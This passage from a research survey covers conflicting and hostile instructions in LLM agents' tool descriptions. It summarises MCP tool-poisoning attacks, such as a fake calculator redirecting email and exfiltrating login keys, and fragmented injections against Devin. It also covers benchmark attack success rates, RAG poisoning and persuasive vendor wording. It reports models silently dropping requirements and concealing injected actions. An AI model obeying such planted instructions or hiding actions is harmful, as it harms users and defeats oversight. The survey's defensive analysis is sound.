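OpenAI has trained models on such conflicts. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) created tasks with simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, and had a second model write messages designed to make the model being trained break them. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

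Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy precisely enough to show what it does with rival providers. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the roles from system to developer, user and tool, let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy everything role *i* asks for. Then

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set contains at least one response
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Under this rule, the model follows each role's instructions if they are compatible with those of the roles above, and otherwise ignores them. This works well when each role has a single author. But suppose the system message includes one provider's instruction to use the notes tool first and another's to use the security scanner first. No response satisfies both, so *C*₁ is empty. Read literally, the rule then tells the model to ignore the whole system message, including the operator's own instructions.

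The rule has an even stranger result in the lease example. An agent can satisfy both the tracker and the document store by never opening a document, so *C*₁ isn't empty. The user's request for a summary requires opening one, but the user ranks below the two vendors, who know nothing of each other. Under the rule, the agent must therefore ignore the request.

OpenAI surely doesn't intend either outcome. The training tasks avoid both by always putting the opposing instruction in a lower-ranked role, so they give the model no practice with conflicting tool descriptions.

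### How much models notice about a source

A host could put information about each provider into the context and hope the model takes it into account. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action. They changed only whether a statement came from a trusted source, and kept the statement itself, its position, the task and the policy the same.

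The change led to a different action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence. These effects are small for something that should often be decisive, and they suggest that a label such as "verified partner" or "unverified server" would often make no difference to what the agent does. They don't show that the models usually believed untrusted text, because a model that rejected the statement both times would also have acted the same way.

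Language can also affect which directive a model follows. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents 78,894 test cases in six languages. According to the summary in *Position, Role or Label?*, models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. If the same is true of tool text, a foreign vendor's directive could lose influence just because it is in a different language.

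### Models rarely report the conflict

Users could correct a bad choice if the agent told them about it. In WhoWins, at most 2.92% of decided replies to conflicts between two sources mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed replies that used other wording. In one exception, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five conflicting instructions and then followed the user's, calling it "the most immediate and explicit instruction".

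The models in a second study could usually recognise a conflict when asked. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 requests for texts such as emails and travel plans, then added contradictory requirements. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether a request contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 49%.

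He and colleagues then gave models the same kind of request without asking about conflicts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning the requirements it had dropped in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best but alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and, in the other 9%, resolved the conflict itself and said so.

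This happened far more often in ConInstruct than in WhoWins, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. All the requirements in ConInstruct came from the user in one message, so the user was the obvious person to ask. An agent with conflicting tool descriptions would have to tell users about text they have probably never seen.

The detection scores may also overstate how well models detect conflicts between tool providers' instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when the two requirements were of the same type, such as two lengths, but 74.6% when they were of different types, such as a required phrase and a required tone. The tracker's requirement for a full log and the document store's ban on sharing are closer to the second kind, because neither mentions the other's subject and the conflict appears only when the agent considers what a log entry would contain.

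## When one of several providers is hostile

Conflicts between honest providers usually leave the user with a poor result. A hostile provider can do much more harm, such as stealing files, and can do it through other companies' tools. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that places harmful instructions in a tool's definition, usually in its description.

### How one server can misuse another's tool

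The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one with a tool that supposedly added numbers. The adding tool's description made a false claim about how the email tool worked. When the user asked for an email, the agent sent it to the attacker, even if the user had named someone else as the recipient. The agent didn't mention this, and the change was visible only in the details of the call.

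The attack did not require the user to add any numbers, because the model had read the false claim along with all the other tool descriptions, and the claim affected its next call to the email tool. The email server worked correctly and received what looked like an ordinary request. Willison attributes such cases to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them for someone who lacks them.

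An agent is about as exposed as its least trustworthy connection, and the possible damage depends on what its most powerful connection can do. A hostile calculator can do little harm through an agent that otherwise only reads weather forecasts, but a lot through one that can read contracts and send email. Each new connection adds to the risk. If every server independently had a 1% chance of being hostile, an agent with ten servers would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one hostile server, and an agent with 20 would have about an 18% chance.

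A server can also become hostile after the user has approved it, by changing its description. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". If the new description only affects how the agent uses other tools, the hostile server may never appear in the record of tools that the user sees.

Limiting each provider's authority to its own tool would prevent the email attack, because a calculator's vendor would have no say over email. It wouldn't prevent another attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which the calculator's description led Cursor to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the calculator in an extra field. That demand concerned only the vendor's own tool, so to refuse it, the agent would have had to question why adding two numbers requires a login key.

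### How often agents comply

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often such attacks work without added defences. They tested 18 models in 12 configurations: 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to OpenAI's API. Each agent had an honest server with five tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was always harmless. Across 45 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests (22.9%).

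An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent made a call to the attacker's address. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached that address in only 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total. This figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call but did not forward it. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

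The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none checked the descriptions for harmful instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%. To prevent name collisions, it does not load two tools with the same name, and this happened to block some attacks because 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name.

The choice of model mattered far more.

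| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These tests date from July 2026, so they don't cover models released since. A second full run gave the same verdict in 93.5% of tests. The researchers didn't measure how well the models completed tasks without an attack, so a low rate could reflect frequent failure to use tools rather than good judgment. A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out its instructions.

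A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists a hostile provider. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, an earlier benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2. These differences most likely depend on how much each developer trains its models to resist.

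Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data. People who can keep trying new wording are a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and conceal it when giving its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

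Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker may need only one success. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. The researchers also took a sample of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

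The competition made attacks easier in some ways, since participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But each attacker controlled only one part of one source, so the results don't show what happens when several sources are hostile.

### One attacker, several sources

An attacker can also split an attack across several sources, so that no single text contains all of it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of nine ways prompt injections differ.

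| Property | The two possibilities |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as trusted, or as untrusted. |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts contain parts of it. |
| Visibility | The user's view shows the text, or hides it. |
| Interpretability | A reader can understand the text directly, or must decode or translate it first. |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or only under a stated condition. |
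| Agent state | The attack makes no lasting change to the agent, or alters something it keeps, such as its memory. |
| Topic | The attack concerns the subject of the user's task, or something else. |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content. |
| Task completion | The attacker wants the user's task to succeed, or to fail. |

Invariant Labs' email attack was in one piece and changed only the content of an action the user wanted. A check on which tools the agent calls would not have caught it, because the user had asked for an email and the agent sent one.

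Chang and colleagues illustrate fragmentation with a demonstration attack on the coding agent Devin. Two web pages, neither sufficient alone, led Devin to expose its files on the public internet. Instructions on one page made the files available on a local server, and instructions on the other opened that server to outsiders.

The same could happen with tool providers. A host that reviews each server's text separately might approve two descriptions that are harmful only in combination, just as a test of every pair can miss a conflict among three directives. A search for conflicts could also miss the two descriptions, because they needn't contradict each other.

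Most tests don't cover divided attacks. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on simple ones, with a single visible text and no conditions. They also checked all 144 pairings of categories from two different properties and found 19 that no benchmark covered. StepJack, the benchmark designed for divided attacks, tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, not agents that read several vendors' tool descriptions.

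A good score on a narrow benchmark can be misleading. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks that the researchers selected from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. They then rewrote the attacks so that each applied only under a certain condition, concerned the user's own topic and changed only the content of an action. Seven of the 40 new versions succeeded.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding which of an agent's sources are compromised. The program sends the agent realistic requests, examines what it retrieves, and adjusts the requests to reach material it hasn't yet seen. When the program finds a harmful instruction, it temporarily neutralises it so that the search can move on to others. In a test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, it found 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for a simulated user who only chatted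 with the agent.

The PI-Hunter tests include one or several compromised sources, each with one or several harmful instructions, but the published results combine all four arrangements. The results also measure how many planted instructions the program finds, not how many the agent obeys. They therefore don't show whether two hostile sources are more dangerous than one.

### Attackers with incompatible aims

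Two hostile providers may not know about each other and may want different things. For example, each might want every email the agent sends to go to that provider's own address. No published experiment seems to test independent attackers giving one agent incompatible instructions. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, includes agents that deliberately contradict one another, but they work together to derail the task.

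The closest experiment concerns false facts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a model, which uses them to answer questions. Each attacker planted documents supporting a different wrong answer to the same question. The researchers compared seven attack methods, first alone and then against rivals. The table shows four of them, with a retrieval score from 0 to 1 for how well the attacker's documents did in the search.

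| Method | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |

An attack's success when used alone didn't predict its success against a competing attack. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG did much better than AdvDecoding when each was the only attack, but consistently lost to it when the two competed directly.

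Chen and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to summarise each method's competitive strength as a number *θ*. The model is Luce's rule for two options, with *e*^*θ* as each option's strength. GASLITE's *θ* was 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's was 0.11, so under this model GASLITE has an 83% chance of beating PoisonedRAG.

These results may not carry over to tool descriptions. The methods that lost most of their success also lost their places in the search results, because rivals' documents displaced theirs. If a host loads every tool description at the start, one attacker's text can't displace another's, so both would reach the model. Displacement is more likely when the host finds tool definitions through a search.

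Researchers testing competing directives would first need to measure each attacker's success rate alone. If two attackers each succeed in 20% of these tests, and neither attack affects the other, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of tests with both present. A combined rate well below 36% would suggest that the attacks interfere with each other, perhaps because two suspicious texts make the model more cautious. A rate above 36% would suggest that one attack makes the agent more receptive to the other.

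The researchers would also have to swap the demands between the attackers, as Chen and colleagues did with the wrong answers, because agents obey some demands more readily than others. They would have to vary the order of the servers too, because position matters so much in conflicts between benign instructions. And they should record what harm the agent did, whether it reported the conflict and whether it finished the task, since an agent that obeys neither attacker still fails the user if it abandons the task.

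### Hostile or merely pushy

Many vendors write text that favours their own products without meaning any harm. An instruction to call a notes tool before any other is pushy, while one that diverts the user's email is hostile. A host might try to tell the two kinds apart by their wording, their effect or whether the user consented to them.

The wording of tool descriptions is the easiest thing to check automatically. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for typical patterns of instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions from public servers, six of them only because they named another tool from the same server, for example to recommend it instead.

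Even a small rate of false alarms matters when hostile tools are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 descriptions are hostile. At those rates, the scanner would flag about 44 hostile descriptions and 713 honest ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct.

The problem is not limited to one simple scanner, because harmless and harmful instructions can have the same form. In the MCP project's own sample instruction, a database server tells the agent to save exports with another provider's file tool. Invariant Labs' attack also consisted of one provider's text about another provider's tool, but it harms the user. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about a document that contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to do what the document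 requires.

Judging an instruction by its effect avoids some of these mistakes. The host or the agent checks where data would go, what would change and whether the task requires it. The tracker's demand for a full log is politely worded and probably well meant, but complying would still send a confidential lease to another company. An attacker who wanted the lease could use the same wording. Checking the effect would stop the transfer in both cases, even if no one knew what the vendor intended.

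Harmful effects are harder to recognise when they stay close to what the user asked for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, give the example of a workshop announcement that is correct except for the starting time. A check would need the correct time to catch that error. They tested seven models, and on every one, attacks that aimed for an almost correct result succeeded more often than ordinary attacks aimed at fixed targets. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, ordinary attacks succeeded in 3.2% of language tasks, while attacks aimed at a subtle error succeeded in 36.7%.

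The user's consent can separate cases that look alike in wording and effect. Sending the lease to the tracker's vendor is a service if the firm has agreed to keep complete records there, and a leak otherwise. But providers and software makers disagree about what installing a server means. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, similarly expects users to vet outside servers before connecting them.

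This position is reasonable for programs that users install knowingly, since no framework can make a malicious program safe. But it relies too heavily on consent when users can't see what they are agreeing to. Someone who connects a calculator hasn't agreed to let its vendor redirect email. In Invariant Labs' tests, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call to the calculator, but the dialog didn't show the login key that the call contained.

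The three tests can give different answers for the same text.

| Text | Wording | Effect | Would the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file tool's description recommends another tool from the same server | A scanner may flag it | The agent picks a better tool | Yes |
| A notes tool demands the first call in every task | Forceful | An unnecessary call | Perhaps, if it costs little |
| A tracker asks for a full log of all work | Ordinary | The lease goes to another company | Only if the firm wants such a log |
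| A calculator's description misstates how the email tool works | Resembles technical advice | A stranger receives the user's email | No |

A request for secrecy is one of the better warning signs that a provider is hostile. Invariant Labs' hostile descriptions included instructions to keep information from the user, and the competition rewarded attacks that the agent concealed. A vendor that is merely pushy usually has little reason to hide that its tool ran first. An honest provider may still ask an agent to leave internal codes or error details out of its answer, so a host would need to distinguish omitting such details from hiding an action.

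## How a tool's description sways the choice between rivals

Even a vendor that makes no unusual demands wants agents to choose its tool, so its description of when to use the tool is also an implicit instruction to choose it. Two such instructions conflict when the tools do the same job and the task needs that job done only once. Suppose the firm in the lease example connects a second document store. The user wants one copy of the summary on file, so the agent can follow only one vendor's instruction, even if neither vendor mentions the other.

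Neither directive binds the agent, which should choose the store that serves the user better. But for each tool, the model receives only the name, description and input schema that the vendor wrote. These leave out the tool's price, speed and failure rate unless someone adds them. If two descriptions list the same functions, the model has little basis for choosing except their wording and the order in which the tools are listed.

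### The first measurements

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (May 2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues measured how the wording of a tool's description affects how often a model uses it. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could fulfil it, and added a second copy of the tool with an edited description. They ran every test with the two copies in both orders, because GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first of two identical tools. A ratio of 3 in the table means that the model correctly used the edited copy three times as often as the original.

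| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the most effective for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The model should call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of these claims in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several edits together, in a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

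The single sentence most effective at getting a tool chosen combined a boast with a command. Adding it was free for the vendor, and GPT-4.1 still handled about 80% of requests correctly, so the edit moved usage between tools without making the agent better or worse. In a wider test of ten models, o4-mini was the most sensitive to this sentence and used tools that had it 17 times as often as their competitors. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason before it answers, so reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from such wording. When a tool with this sentence competed against one with several edits combined, each was chosen about equally often.

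A vendor can also automate the search for persuasive wording. In *ToolTweak* (October 2025), Sneh, Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite a tool's name and description, measured how often an agent then chose the tool, and fed the result back for another attempt, for up to ten rounds. Each tool competed with four real tools for the same job, so an agent with no preference would have chosen it 20% of the time. Agents chose the rewritten tools 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed paragraph of sales text, adapted from Faghih and colleagues' edits, did better than the automated method on five of the six models.

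Sneh and colleagues also tested paraphrasing as a defence. The agent's own model rewrote every description in a neutral style and then chose a tool from the rewritten list. The table shows how often four of the models chose the promoted tool.

| Model | Fixed sales text | Fixed text, paraphrased | Automated text | Automated text, paraphrased | Automated text adapted to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
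| DeepSeek Chat | 69% | 30% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89% | 23% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 38% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 33% | 46% | 34% | 47% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the advantage of crude sales text but much less of the advantage that the automated method's text had. When that method was run against an agent that already paraphrased descriptions, it recovered part of the lost advantage on most models and all of it on Qwen. One likely reason is that paraphrasing changed the descriptions but not the names, so a tool could keep a flattering name.

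Another defence used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The promotional descriptions scored about the same as ordinary ones, so no threshold separated the two groups. But they were usually much longer, so a filter that also considers length might catch more of them.

### What later studies changed

These experiments planted sales text in otherwise identical or comparable listings. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, examined tools as their vendors had described them. They gave seven models ten groups of five real tools, with 100 requests for each group, and measured how far the choices departed from an even split:

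*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

Here *K* is the number of tools and *P*ᵢ is the share of calls that tool *i* received. If one of five tools gets every call, *δ* is 0.8. The models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, so an even split would have required moving 25% to 37% of the calls to a different tool.

Promotional wording had little consistent influence on these choices. The best predictor was how closely a description matched the meaning of the request, and even a calculation using seven features of each tool explained less than 40% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the real listings in the sample may have contained little strong sales text, and 50 tools are too few to detect a modest effect. Descriptions still mattered, since swapping those of the most and least popular tools in each group changed about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices.

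A model's preference for a tool can also come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one tool's details, and that tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A vendor whose documentation appears all over the web may therefore have an advantage before a host loads any descriptions.

As a remedy, the researchers had a smaller model list the tools capable of the task and then picked one at random. This model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice sharply reduced the bias in GPT-4.1 mini's selections, but it ignores real differences in quality between capable tools, so it suits a host only if the tools are about equally good or nobody knows which is better.

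The most recent controlled study shifted attention from descriptions to input schemas. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models from 2026 on five common tasks, such as sending an email. In the main experiments, they changed one part of a tool's definition at a time. Their statistical model is Luce's rule with the strength of each tool written as

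*v*ᵢ = *e*^(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the changed text and 0 if it doesn't, *β* measures the effect of the change, and *γ*ᵢ measures the effect of the tool's place in the list. For GPT-5.4 mini choosing among three email tools, a description that explained more had a *β* of 1.37, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 4. Naming the recipient field `to` instead of `recipient_id` had a *β* of 4.13, which multiplies them by about 62.

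Some of these schema effects reflect a sensible reading of the text. The name `recipient_id` suggests an internal number, but the requests contained email addresses. Given two tools, models chose the one with `recipient_id` in 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was named `receiver` instead, they chose that tool in 35% to 51%. Adding the same explanation to both tools' fields removed the disadvantage of `recipient_id`. Other preferences are harder to justify. When a tool for creating issues took its inputs in separate fields, models chose it over an equally capable tool with one combined field in at least 93% of trials.

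Li and colleagues tested the effect of fuller explanations in tool descriptions. The fuller description clearly increased selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and never clearly reduced it. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The study didn't test praise, so its results don't show that sales language has lost its effect.

### Praise without information

An edit like "actively maintained" mixes promotion with a factual claim, so Faghih and colleagues' results don't show what praise does by itself. Wang (2026) separated the two in *Advertising to Agents*. Each trial gave a model one request and two listings, and the model had to call exactly one tool. Both listings contained the same account of what the tool does. Wang added praise or a checkable specification to one listing and evened out the lengths with neutral filler. A script confirmed that the praise contained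 no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Wang ran every pair in both orders.

Wang preregistered two of the three studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. The preregistered studies tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on up to 14 applications such as weather forecasts and email. Wang kept three applications sealed until the analysis was final. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model chose the edited listing in the other applications.

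| Addition | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | – | +44 | +43 |
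| Specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

When the edited listing used all four kinds of praise, nano chose it in 96% of trials, up from 53%, and mini chose it in 90%, up from 47%. Promised outcomes had no clear effect on either model once Wang corrected for the number of tests, and authority had no clear effect on nano.

A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. Few people who ask for tomorrow's weather care about grid resolution, so the specification gave the models little reason to prefer the tool. In a separate check, the models did favor a tool whose listing stated a capability the task needed over one whose listing stated a worse capability. This raised the better tool's share by 43 points for nano, about as much as all four kinds of praise did, and by 50 for mini, more than the praise did. Wang also tried Faghih and colleagues' boast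 and command, which added 49 points for nano and 38 for mini.

The third study was exploratory and compared neutral descriptions with sales-heavy ones on five models: the same two, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude chose the tool with the sales-heavy description in 68% of trials and DeepSeek did so in 95%, with the other three models in between. Claude didn't respond to any single kind of praise. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to the praise had almost no further effect, though most of the models were already choosing the praised tool nearly every time. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the effect, because Wang chose applications that had shown large effects in earlier runs, and the sales text was longer and included some words about capabilities.

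The preregistered results are provisional, because two independent raters had not yet checked whether any of the praise phrases contain factual claims. Including every phrase leads to the same conclusions. Mini's praise tests also covered only three of the 11 applications outside the sealed set. In the sealed applications, all four kinds of praise together added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a clear effect there, but the tests were too small to detect a single-phrase effect of less than about 16 points.

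### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

If two tools are equally good, the user loses little when the agent picks one because its description praises it. Wang therefore also added praise to the descriptions of tools that couldn't do what the user asked. For example, one request was to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. The praised tool allowed three recipients per message, and its rival allowed 500.

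With all four kinds of praise, nano chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small 51% of the time, up from 16%. Mini did so 21% of the time, up from 0%, based on two applications. Neither model chose a tool with the wrong coverage, such as a US-only weather service for a forecast in Nairobi, with or without praise. The table shows nano's results for each numeric limit. Code execution and data analysis come from the sealed set and don't count towards the 16% and 51%.

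| Task | Praised tool's limit | Rival's limit | Chose the praised tool's listing without praise | With all four kinds of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
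| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

Praise harmed tool choice most when the comparison took some work, such as converting units or noticing a small shortfall. Wang separated numeric limits from coverage limits only after seeing the data, and six tasks are too few to establish the cause. Claude is a partial exception to the result on coverage. In the exploratory study, it chose a tool with the wrong coverage and a sales-heavy description in 18% of trials, but Wang doesn't report how often it chose that tool without the sales text.

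Praise hardly ever led a model to choose a tool that required unnecessary access to personal data. That test was easier because the user stated explicitly in the request that the task didn't need such data.

### The order of the list

When two listings were identical, nano and mini both chose the first tool about 86% of the time, a lead of about 72 percentage points over the second. In the exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead chose the second of two neutral listings in 79% of trials.

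Li and colleagues tested the same Claude model and found the opposite. When two tools for placing orders differed only in server name, tool name or description, the model chose the first one every time. The studies used different tasks and settings, so the direction of the preference seems to depend on more than the model.

The order of the tools matters least when their text gives the model a good reason to choose one. In Wang's tests, order had no effect when only one tool covered the right region. Li and colleagues added an optional `cc` field to one of two email tools. When the user didn't ask to copy anyone in, models chose mainly by position. When the user did, all five models chose the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

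Strong praise can also outweigh position. A tool described with all four phrases and listed second got 98% of nano's choices, while a plainly described tool listed first got 76%. For mini, the two shares were about equal.

### Structured fields, labels and warnings

Wang's second preregistered study put the limits in separate fields instead of prose. The table shows how often the models chose the capable tool when its rival's numeric limit was too small.

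| Format | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| Separate fields, with the praise in a field of its own | 75% | 87% |
| Separate fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

The structured fields helped nano mostly by weakening the effect of the praise. Without any praise, nano already chose the capable tool in 84% of trials with prose descriptions. For mini, the fields made no clear difference until the praise was removed. The fields also made nano less dependent on order. They work only if the vendor fills them in truthfully, which Wang didn't test.

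Wang's exploratory study, on three consumer applications, also tested remedies that left the sales text in place and warned the model about it. A "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy tool lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but by 3 in DeepSeek. Four models still chose the labelled tool more than half the time. A three-star rating as a "commercial partner" lowered its share by 13 to 42 points. Both remedies require someone to decide which tools get the label or rating.

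Claude chose the sales-heavy tool 12 points less often when the system prompt warned that some tools were commercial partners, but the warning had no clear effect on the other four models. A detailed warning helped more in IH-Benchmark, though it was about unwanted instructions in tool results. Praise in a tool's description may be harder to guard against because it contains no instruction for the model to recognise and refuse.

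### Informative and persuasive wording

One objection to removing vendors' wording is that good descriptions help agents choose well. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases where a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 where it left out what the tool returns. An agent that relies on such descriptions may fail to choose the right tool or may call it incorrectly.

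The same researchers collected ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and improved one server's description in each group. They corrected errors, stated what the tool was for and when to call it, filled in missing details and cut clutter. Models chose the server with the improved description 72% of the time, whereas an even split would have been 20%. The advantage was largest for vague requests such as "Read file."

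The model called a server more often when its documentation was clear, but the five servers were equivalent, so the extra calls didn't go to a better product. The model also can't check whether a description is accurate, so a precise but false one might have drawn as many calls.

One way to tell informative wording from persuasive wording is to compare how it affects an agent's choice across different requests. An informative sentence makes the agent more likely to choose the tool only for requests that suit it. For example, "Maximum recipients per message: 3" should make the agent more likely to choose the tool for a short note to a colleague and less likely to choose it for a newsletter. A persuasive sentence makes the agent more likely to choose the tool whether or not it suits the request. Wang's praise fits this description, since it led agents to call both tools that were as good as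 their rivals and tools that couldn't do the job. The `cc` field worked as information, because it decided the choice only when the user wanted to copy someone in.

By this test, a false specification also counts as persuasive. If the description of the tool with a limit of three recipients gave the limit as 500, the agent would choose that tool for requests it can't fulfil. A host would have to run the tool as well as read its description to detect this.

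Some sentences in a tool's description both inform the agent and promote the tool. A forecast resolution of 9 km is useful to a sailor planning a route, but in Wang's tests, stating it also got the tool chosen over a rival that didn't mention its resolution and might have had a better one. Instructions on when to call a tool can have similar effects. "Use this to read configuration files" helps the agent, while "use this whenever the user mentions a file" directs requests to the tool that another might handle better. Anthropic's advice to explain when a model shouldn't use a tool is helpful here, because the explanation helps the agent avoid unsuitable calls, even though the vendor loses those calls.

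## Why vendors have an incentive to escalate

Vendors escalate when they make their text more forceful, flattering or exclusive to win against other vendors. Even an honest vendor can have a business reason to do this. The argument that vendors will escalate has four premises.

1. The wording of a tool's description affects how often agents choose the tool.
2. Persuasive wording is cheap.
3. A vendor earns more when agents choose its tool more often.
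4. Nobody checks a vendor's claims before agents act on them.

If all four are true, each vendor gains by strengthening its text, whatever its competitors write.

### Testing the premises

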